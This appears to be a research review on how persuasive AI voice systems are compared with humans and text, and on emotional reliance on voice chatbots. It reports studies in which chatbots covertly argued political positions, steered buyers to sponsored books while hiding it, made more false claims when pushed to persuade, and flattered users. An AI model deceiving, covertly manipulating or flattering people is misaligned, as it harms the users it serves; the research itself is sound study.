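AI calls were no more likely than human calls to end within ten seconds, so borrowers were not simply hanging up when they heard a machine. But among the first calls that each borrower answered, AI calls lasted just 28 seconds on average and were 21 percentage points less likely than human calls to produce a promise to pay. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise they had made to an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything.

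The AI and human callers differed in much more than voice. The AI followed a script, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and sounded obviously synthetic. Long silences ended 22% of its calls. Human callers rang more often and, until April 2022, pressured borrowers by phoning relatives and colleagues far more often than the AI did. Even after the lender banned such calls in the first days, the AI collected 9.4 points less. The experiment is a poor guide to how much a modern voice system would collect, but it is the best evidence that a few AI calls can affect people for a year, in this case by making them less cooperative.

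AI callers do better when they have something attractive to offer. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at persuading borrowers to renew a loan. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%.

Newer voices are closer to human ones. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Each caller was either a human or one of six AI voice systems, including ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and a full-duplex version of the Llama model. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% when the caller claimed to be a relative in distress. The best AI voice, from the company Sesame, was rated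 about as well as the human callers and sometimes slightly better.

The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. This is not very informative, since people who say they would do what a caller asks will tend to call that caller persuasive. The participants also listened to recordings, so none of them experienced a quick reply to something they had said, even from the full-duplex model.

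### Speech compared with text

Comparing how people respond to spoken and written messages can show whether a voice adds anything to the words. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), which suggests that the quality of the synthetic speech may explain why. In its own experiment, a conversational agent recommended a camera to 212 participants, either in writing, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice with prosody fitted to what the user already knew.

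People usually stress what is new to the listener. To a customer who has just asked for a light camera, a shop assistant might say "This one weighs only *three hundred grams*." A synthetic voice that stresses "weighs" sounds as if it is not responding to the request. In an experiment, participants who heard an agent with prosody fitted to the conversation in this way had a more positive attitude towards the camera's brand than those who read text. They also found the agent more human and its advice more personal, and a statistical analysis linked these impressions to the more positive attitude.

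This is fair evidence that the sound of a voice can make a recommendation more effective. But it comes from one product and a modest sample, and the outcome was liking for the brand rather than camera purchases. If synthetic speech must reach a certain quality to beat text, the older null results are weak evidence about today's systems, which produce natural prosody far more reliably.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested spoken argument with a more recent language model, GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. The AI then argued for the other side in four turns, and participants rated the claim again after each of its messages. In the audio group, 24 people could speak to a cascaded system built around GPT-5, which answered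 in clips of up to 30 seconds.

The audio group moved further in the AI's direction than a control group that discussed an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats. A difference this large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. Two groups that typed also moved further than the control group, so the experiment shows that GPT-5 can persuade people in either format.

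The study by Moore and colleagues cannot show which format works better, because they recruited some of the groups at different times and warn against comparing them closely. The control group also seems to have had only nine people, judging from the total of 171 across all four groups. Members of the audio group could also read a transcript of the conversation, as people can when using ChatGPT on a screen but not when answering a telephone.

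*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between a full-duplex voice and text, though it did not involve persuasion. An AI interviewed survey respondents by voice or by text. Spoken answers were much longer, came faster and were more conversational, but many respondents chose text when they had the option. A persuader could use the longer answers to learn which arguments matter to a person, but an experiment would have to test whether that makes the persuader more effective.

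### One AI voice against another

Other large experiments compare AI voices only with each other. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) reports five field experiments with 123,946 calls from chatbots to customers. The researchers varied the form of the message, the emotional tone, and the apparent age and gender of the voice.

Plain statements worked better than ordinary or rhetorical questions. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no difference overall, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The results also depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend.

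Jia and colleagues conclude that no voice is best for everyone. That general conclusion is safer than any claim about which voice suits which customer, because with so many combinations, some of the finer patterns may be due to chance even in a sample this large. One of the clearest results also compares a statement with a question, which differ in wording as well as sound. Still, a company that makes thousands of calls a day can keep testing AI voices on different groups of customers until it finds what works for each, whereas human callers cannot change their voices so easily.

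An experiment at Brigham Young University separated the voice from the argument more cleanly. As *The Sound of Persuasion* explains, earlier research found gender gaps in political persuasion, but men and women tend to differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound. The researchers therefore had 4,300 people talk by telephone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions but were randomly assigned a male or female voice.

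Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Male voices had no such disadvantage. The AI adapted to each person, so the wording varied between conversations. But its instructions were the same and the voices were assigned at random, so any systematic difference must have started with how people responded to the voice. The experiment is good evidence that a voice can affect persuasion by calling up a stereotype, even when it makes no difference on average.

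In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a chatbot dispatcher call 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. With some drivers, the chatbot used interjections and fillers, the equivalents of "oh" and "um". These words raised the probability of a response by at least 5.6%, conversation length by 24.9% and the probability that the driver intended to accept the job by 10.1%. Drivers were also more willing to give information to this version, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust.

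With other drivers, the chatbot began by disclosing that it was a chatbot, which reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. The fillers improved the results even for these drivers. The 11% fall is far smaller than the 80% that Luo and colleagues found for loan renewals. But responding to a dispatcher commits a driver to much less than taking out a loan, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much disclosure reduces a caller's success.

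The result suggests that the fillers GPT-Live uses to cover a delay could also make it more persuasive. But fillers change the speaker's wording and apparent personality as well as the rhythm, so the experiment does not show how speed alone affects persuasion.

### From experiments to ordinary conversations

Some weaknesses in these studies probably make the measured effects too small, while others make them too large. Old technology probably makes them too small. OpenAI's 65% ratio comes from a 2024 model, and voice systems have since become much more knowledgeable and expressive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI now persuades better than human experts in typed conversation. Even the scripted debt collector improved during the study. Upgrades in late 2021 raised what it collected in the first four days of calls by 3 percentage points, compared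 with an average gap of 12 points between it and human callers at that stage. A repeat of OpenAI's test with a current system would therefore probably give a ratio above 65%.

Survey experiments exaggerate in another way, because participants have agreed to listen and usually receive payment for it. In the debt-collection experiment, borrowers answered only about 14% of the AI's calls on the first day. The average effect of a campaign depends on both numbers:

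*effect per call made = share of calls answered × effect on those who answer*

If a conversation moves opinion by 2.6 points, as in the invented example, and 14% of people answer, the average effect is about 0.36 points per call. People in debt have a special reason to avoid the phone, so other callers may reach a larger share. Someone who opens ChatGPT is already listening, but a user who wants help with a recipe may not want to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with typed conversations, found that a chatbot that covertly argued its case during ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

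The survey participants also had nothing at stake when they named a preferred party or said they would send money to a caller. They might hesitate if they had to make the transfer. Stated opinions may not even show which methods change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation in typed conversations between how far different versions of an AI shifted attitudes and how far they changed actions such as signing a petition. The repayment data are more convincing evidence about behaviour because the lender recorded what people paid.

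Most of the surveys also measured effects very soon after they occurred. The exception is OpenAI's follow-up after a week, which found almost no remaining effect. Opinions can even drift back during a conversation. When Moore and colleagues tracked individual beliefs from turn to turn, about half of the participants barely changed their views, while the others shifted a lot early on and then moved part of the way back. Asking people for a number after every message may itself affect how their opinions change, for instance by encouraging them to give consistent answers.

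Health calls could provide better evidence of lasting change, because patients have to decide again each day whether to follow advice. The review *Digital interventions in medication adherence* describes a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI application had 32.7% higher insulin adherence than the comparison group. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI calls to people with this heart rhythm disorder after they had left hospital. The trial mainly tested whether the calls were feasible.

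These patients presumably wanted to stay well, and reminders and clear instructions can help people do what they already have reason to do, without changing their minds. Persuading a reluctant person is harder, as the debt-collection results illustrate. Borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder, repaid almost as much in the long run to the AI as to humans. The AI fell furthest behind humans with borrowers who had poor scores and probably found it harder to pay.

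No published trial appears to have tested a speech-to-speech model on live fundraising calls, or a full-duplex system on persuading people in live conversation. The evidence on the newest systems comes from recordings, interviews and tests of conversational quality.

### Response speed

*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen University (Lavnikevich, 2026), comes closest to isolating the effect of speed. In the experiment, 34 people read questions aloud to a simulated voice assistant, which answered after either 400 or 6,000 ms. The answers were written in advance, and participants knew that half were wrong. They had to decide whether they believed each answer.

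Lavnikevich expected people to believe quick answers more for simple questions and slow answers more for complex ones. Instead, participants tended to believe quick answers more often for both kinds, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a typed version with 36 people, the results were closer to the prediction but also not significant. Further analyses suggested that delay matters more when people find it hard to judge whether an answer is correct, which is also when they are most likely to miss an error.

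Participants were too trusting at either speed. In the voice version, they believed 68.2% of the answers although only 50% were correct, so they must have believed at least 36% of the wrong answers, even if they believed every correct one. They did so after an explicit warning about errors, which ordinary users rarely get before each conversation.

The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. Its two delays were also much further apart than those of competing products today, such as Gemini 4 Live and GPT-Live, which differ by less than a second. Believing an answer to a factual question is different from being persuaded by an argument. Speed might still affect persuasion indirectly, by keeping people in the conversation. In the virtual reality study by Maslych and colleagues, 25 of 54 participants said fast replies were the main reason they chose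 their favourite character, though the characters were not trying to persuade anyone.

The table sorts the experiments by what the researchers varied.

| What varied | Study | Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human voice | OpenAI | Over 3,800 people in the US | Hypothetical party preference | AI had 78% (clips) and 65% (conversations) of the human effect |
| AI or human caller | Choi and colleagues | Late borrowers in China | Money repaid | AI collected 9 points less on the first day |
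| AI or human voice; recording or transcript | Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 US adults | Stated compliance with a scam | Best AI voice rated about level with humans |
| Speech or text | *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* | 212 people | Attitude to a brand | Speech with fitted prosody beat text |
| Spoken argument or unrelated chat | Moore and colleagues | 24 people in the audio group | Agreement with a claim | Argument shifted beliefs more |
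| Tone, age, gender and phrasing | Jia and colleagues | 123,946 calls | Customers' response | No voice was best for everyone |
| Male or female AI voice | *The Sound of Persuasion* | 4,300 people | Political views | No overall difference |
| Fillers; disclosure | Xu and colleagues | 11,000 truck drivers | Response and intention to accept a job | Fillers helped, disclosure hurt |
| Response speed | Lavnikevich | 34 people | Belief in factual answers | Predicted effect not significant |

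Only the last row isolates response speed, and it measures belief in factual answers, not persuasion. A rule of thumb from statistics indicates how large a proper test would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people:

*people per group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²*

The openly persuasive conversation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions are spread). If a spoken conversation has the same effect and quick replies account for half of it, an experiment comparing quick and delayed replies would need about 500 people per group to detect the difference of 0.18. If quick replies account for a tenth, the difference is 0.036 and each group needs about 12,300 people,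 or nearly 25,000 in total. That is far more than in a typical laboratory study, but the experiments by Jia and colleagues averaged about 24,800 calls each. A company that already makes calls on this scale could run the test by adding a second of silence before each reply in half of the calls.

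## Whether findings on text persuasion carry over to speech

No large trial has compared the same AI arguing its case aloud and in writing. Predictions about voice AI therefore rely on much larger experiments with typed conversations. In those experiments, AI changed people's stated views substantially, apparently in large part by supplying many facts. Speech delivers facts more slowly than text, which suggests that voice AI should persuade less. But voice may have other advantages, and some people who would never type to an AI about politics might talk to one.

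### The evidence from text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In all, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that argued for one side, then rated the statement again.

Training after the initial stage affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Two releases of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, while using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added only about 1.6 points. Instructions also mattered. Models shifted opinion by 8.3 points when their only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was to supply facts and evidence.

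The extra persuasion came with less accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product of the extra persuasion rather than its cause, because telling a model to invent facts produced more false claims but no more persuasion. The persuasive effect rose by about 0.30 points with each additional checkable claim.

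Experiments around real elections found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The shift was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker loyalties. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success out of the 27 strategies that the models used.

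Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The instruction to supply information, copied word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues, made no difference on average, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

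The best evidence about quantity comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by many of the same researchers as the *Science* paper. AI beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by about 7. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Under those limits, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

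Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Text can also steer what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot listed those titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot actively recommended them, 61.2% did, so the recommendation mattered far more than the chat format or the order of the list.

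### Fewer words a minute

If quantity of information drives persuasion, speech has a handicap. From 190 studies, Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180. For a conversation of fixed length, the loss is easy to estimate:

*claims delivered = minutes spent on the AI's words × words per minute ÷ words per claim*

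In a ten-minute conversation, a person might spend four minutes composing replies and six reading or listening to the AI. The AI in the contest with human experts made roughly one checkable claim per 50 words. At that rate, six minutes of reading at 238 words a minute covers about 1,430 words and 29 claims, while six minutes of listening at 160 words a minute covers 960 words and 19 claims.

At 0.30 points per claim, the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found, speech would lose about 2.8 points of persuasion from those missing claims. The loss may be smaller, because the contest with experts suggests that each further claim adds less than the one before. If equal percentage cuts in claims reduce persuasion by the same amount, and a cut from 37 to 12 reduces it by 4.2 points, then a cut of a third reduces it by about 1.5. Speech would therefore lose roughly 1.5 to 3 points of an effect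 of about 13, a modest reduction.

The slowed-down AI in that contest is a poor proxy for a voice system. It produced about 36 words a minute, less than a quarter of speaking speed, and still tied with some of the best debaters in the world. Because the researchers both shortened and delayed its messages, the result does not show how much of the 4.2 points was due to the delay.

How long people will listen without a break may be a tighter limit on speech. A 294-word reply takes 74 seconds to read but 110 seconds to say. Researchers who build persuasive speaking systems keep them briefer. Moore and colleagues capped their audio clips at 30 seconds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) limited replies to 125 tokens, or around 95 words. Its spoken conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, counting both speakers. If the AI spoke two thirds of those words, it delivered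 about 84 a minute. The unrestricted AI in the contest with experts delivered about 126 words per minute of conversation, or 50% more. Reading is faster than speaking by about the same proportion.

Several things could shrink or widen this gap. The typical participant in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments typed only 68 words in the whole conversation. Saying that many takes less than half a minute, which would leave the AI more time. But people tend to say more than they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) found that in 957 debates between students and an AI, spoken exchanges were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones. A word of speech may therefore carry less information than a word of text.

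An AI can compensate for a word limit by making more claims per word. The slowed-down AI made one claim per 29 words, compared with about one per 50 when it could write freely. Newer models may do this even without a word limit. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in their experiments. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

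However, listeners can absorb only a limited amount of information. Brysbaert cites research that puts the ideal speed for radio news at 190 words a minute for light material and 170 for dense material. A listener who gets lost has to ask for help, while a reader can slow down or go back. Nobody has measured how many claims a spoken argument can contain before adding more no longer makes it more persuasive.

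The handicap could also be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because readers may skim a 294-word message and miss many of its claims. The number of claims may matter less for behaviour than for opinions. Earlier research cited in the expert study found that information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action.

### What a voice could add

One spoken experiment suggests that much of the persuasive effect of text carries over to speech. Frantzi and colleagues had people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their views. An AI instructed to take the position that feminism has not gone far enough moved people by 0.96 on an 11-point scale, or nearly 10 points out of 100. An AI that took the opposite position moved people by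 0.38.

Those shifts are in the same range as the typed results, even though nobody had told the AI to persuade. Frantzi and colleagues call their system full-duplex because people could interrupt it, but it sent GPT-4o's text to a separate speech model, so it was closer to a cascaded system. The study had no typed group and tested only one topic. The AI brought in new evidence in 98% of the conversations on the more successful side and 88% on the other, which fits the information argument. But it also hedged and changed the subject more often on the weaker side, so the evidence was not the only difference.

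One reason speech might persuade more than text is prosody. The only direct evidence for this is the camera experiment described earlier, in which a voice with fitted prosody did better than text.

A voice may also give people a sense that someone is there, but the evidence that this changes minds is weak. The expert study cites large experiments in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. In the study's own data, people found the slowed-down AI more human than the fast one, yet it persuaded them less. Frantzi and colleagues found something similar with sycophancy, which means flattering people and avoiding real disagreement. People whose AI was sycophantic felt more in agreement with it and rated it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.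 This is only a correlation, because sycophancy was not randomly assigned, but warmth still seems to do more to make a conversation pleasant than to change opinions.

Listeners also have less chance than readers to check claims, but this may make little difference, because readers in these experiments checked so little. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). In the book experiment, only 22% of the people whom the chatbot steered towards sponsored titles noticed any bias, and 15% when it had instructions to hide the steering. Those people could see the titles and descriptions. A spoken assistant that names two or three books gives a shopper less to compare, so the risk may be greater in shopping than in political argument.

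The expert study suggests that long, rapid messages leave people little opportunity to think of counterarguments. Speech might have the same effect because the speaker sets the pace, but listeners can also interrupt with an objection as soon as they think of it. No experiment has tested whether the pace or the chance to interrupt matters more.

Spoken conversations with AI also have more turns. Frantzi and colleagues counted about 16 turns in ten minutes, while the typed contest with experts had a median of six exchanges in 14 minutes. Back-and-forth seems to make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the two formats, but it had only 12 results to compare. Whether 16 short turns persuade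 better than six long ones is unknown.

### Who will stay in the conversation

Nearly all of these trials paid their participants, about £12 an hour in the expert study. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so people who have agreed to such a conversation don't seem to mind it. Far fewer people agree to one outside a survey.

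Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people to talk with a chatbot through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Spending $199.74 produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. When the advertisement offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw it and 73 of them (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote two or more messages. These recruits also engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did.

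The team estimated from such figures that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. But showing the paid advertisement to half of all American adults would gain only about 57,000 votes. The estimate also assumes that the chatbot works as well on these volunteers as on survey participants. It is even harder to get people to commit for longer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that e-mails offering payment went to 4.97 million registered voters and that 4,423 enrolled, fewer than 1 in 1,000.

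Speech could make the largest difference here, because a few more volunteers would make up for a smaller effect on each person. If speech lowers the effect from 13 points to 11, it has to attract only 18% more people to have the same total influence. That means 104 people in 10,000 would have to talk, compared with 88 who would type.

Findings on text persuasion may not carry over to speech. Talking takes less effort than typing, and people can do it while they cook or drive. But many respondents in the interview experiment described earlier chose text when they had the option, and the Chinese borrowers left most of the AI's first-day calls unanswered. Speech may also attract different people, such as those who find reading hard, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than people who type.

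Recruiting people is easier when the persuasion is part of something they already want. Participants in the book experiment had come for a book, so the chatbot did not have to interest them in an argument. The same applies to a voice assistant that recommends products. The weak results from eight weeks of covert political persuasion suggest that this approach works less well for opinions than for purchases.

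### How to separate the arguments

Each argument makes a different prediction about a trial in which the same model argues the same case aloud and in writing:

| Argument | Same length of time | Same number of claims | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts persuade, and speech carries fewer | Text ahead by 1.5 to 3 points | No difference | Strong in text, untested in speech |
| Prosody and presence persuade | Speech makes up some or all of the gap | Speech ahead | One experiment on a camera brand; video slightly better than text |
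| Listeners cannot check | Speech does better with false claims than with true ones | Speech ahead on false claims only | Readers already miss most errors |
| More people will talk than type | No prediction for people paid to stay | No prediction for people paid to stay | Untested |

The most useful trial would have three groups: one that talks with the AI for ten minutes, one that types with it for ten minutes, and one that types with an AI limited to as many claims as the spoken version makes. If the spoken and limited text groups are equally persuaded, and both less than the unrestricted text group, the number of claims explains the difference. If the spoken group is persuaded more than the limited text group, the voice or the format adds to the effect. Planting a few false claims in all three conversations would test whether listeners miss more errors than readers.

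Such a trial would need several thousand conversations in each group to be reliable. The comparison between the normal and slowed-down AI included 1,396 slowed-down conversations, and its margin of error was about ±1.4 points, nearly as large as the smaller predicted gap.

Researchers need a separate trial, with unpaid participants, to measure willingness to talk to a voice AI. They could show some people a button that starts a voice conversation and others a text box, then measure the opinions of everyone who saw either one, including those who ignored it. Excluding people who declined would hide the effect of any difference in willingness between voice and text.

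## Emotional reliance on voices that respond like people

Few people will talk to a persuasive chatbot unless somebody pays them, but some talk to an AI every day because they like its company. Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI system. Developers and psychologists worry that a voice with human timing encourages it, and that attached users are easier to influence. In the main trial of voice, people who talked to ChatGPT became slightly less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time. Researchers know much less about the heaviest users, and almost nothing about how response speed affects reliance.

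### OpenAI's warning in 2024

In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that audio might strengthen people's tendency to attribute human traits to machines by making conversation more human-like. A lifelike voice might also lead people to trust the model too much when it gets facts wrong. In early tests, some users spoke as though they had formed a bond with the model, saying things like "This is our last day together." These remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to study what would happen over longer periods.

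OpenAI also considered how the model might change the way people treat each other. Someone who makes friends with it may need less human company, which might help a lonely person but damage healthy relationships. Users can interrupt the model whenever they like, which is convenient but would be rude with a person, and OpenAI suggested that long use might influence social norms. Researchers have measured how much chatbot users socialise, but no study seems to have tested whether they interrupt other people more.

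### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

OpenAI then ran a longer study with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, with instructions to spend at least five minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices ran on Advanced Voice Mode, with the neutral one instructed to be professional and the engaging one to be warm and expressive. The researchers also randomly assigned the type of topic. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for in life. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own subjects.

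Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at separation from it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. The table gives regression coefficients, where a plus sign means more of the outcome. The two voice columns compare randomly assigned groups, adjusted for time spent. The last column shows only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

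| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | not significant | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences are small, both in points on the questionnaires' four- to six-point scales and in standard deviations.

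The adjustment for time makes the voice results harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. If longer use itself causes dependence, voice has an indirect effect that the adjusted figures leave out:

*total effect of voice = effect at equal time + extra minutes × effect of each minute*

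The engaging-voice group spent 1.81 more minutes a day with the AI than the text group. If each minute raised dependence by 0.03, the extra time would add about 0.05 and cancel about half of the engaging voice's 0.11 advantage over text. If each minute raised it by 0.10, the extra time would add 0.18, and the engaging-voice group would end up more dependent than the text group. The trial cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, because it did not randomise how long people used the AI.

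The extra minutes may not be a sign of attachment either, because a reply takes about 50% longer to hear than to read at the usual speeds of speaking and reading. That difference doesn't explain why people spent 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, so the engaging voice's manner probably held their attention somewhat better.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues also note in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that dependence and problematic use were first measured at the end of the first week. If a voice made people more attached within days, adjusting for these first scores would hide part of the effect. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, only 981 remained in the final analysis. If those who disliked talking to a machine were more likely to drop out, the voice groups would look better than they should.

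The advantages of voice faded as daily use rose. Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed. They found no significant pattern of this kind for the engaging voice. Because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, the neutral voice may have made heavy users withdraw, or the people who used it heavily may already have been different from those who typed heavily.

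Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages, and the results may help explain why text did no better. People disclosed more about themselves when they typed, perhaps because nobody could overhear them, and the chatbot's typed replies were more emotional. It responded with empathy in 47% of its messages in text, 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. But the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that it may have cut people off before they had finished expressing their thoughts. If so, poor turn-taking contributed to the problem, and a full-duplex system that waits while people think might ignore boundaries less often.

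In an exploratory analysis, participants who heard an AI voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent. Each participant heard one of two voices, chosen at random, so this is better evidence than most of the trial's findings about personal characteristics. But it was one of many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance.

Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of the chatbots' effects, because every group in the trial used one. Holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

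### Personal conversations

In the trial, people given personal prompts became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but they were less dependent on the chatbot and had less problematic use. These differences disappeared among people who talked for longer each day. Heavy users given impersonal prompts became more dependent than heavy users who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions without confiding in it.

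Yet personal conversations changed whom people wanted to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed another question from the same trial. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

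The share of people choosing an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points with personal prompts and fell by 1.2 points with impersonal ones. Because the prompts were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to have them again. The figures combine text and voice, and are based on what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to.

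In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes typing about an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had typed to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had typed to a human. The effect also appeared in people who had originally asked for a human. This shift isn't necessarily unhealthy, and it occurred in typed conversations, without a voice.

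### Heavy users and real conversations

The correlations with time spent using ChatGPT look more worrying than the comparisons between groups. People who used it for longer ended the trial lonelier, less social and more dependent. But people who socialised less at the start also used it slightly more. Someone whose relationship has just ended might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

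Phang and colleagues also studied everyday ChatGPT use, where people choose for themselves whether to type or speak. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, they used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones.

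In the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional conversation, so voice itself may not draw out emotion. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The link between voice and emotional conversation could also arise if people use voice at home in the evening and text at work.

The sample also included both the old cascaded voice mode and the much faster Advanced Voice Mode. Emotional signs were slightly more common with the slower mode. This doesn't show that speed reduces attachment, because Advanced Voice Mode was new and people may not yet have got used to it. But if quick replies strongly encouraged emotional conversation, there would probably be some sign of it in this sample.

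The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations, including those of about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed a given emotional sign. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's use stayed steady or became less emotional, but a small group's became more emotional. In a survey with 4,076 replies, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to.

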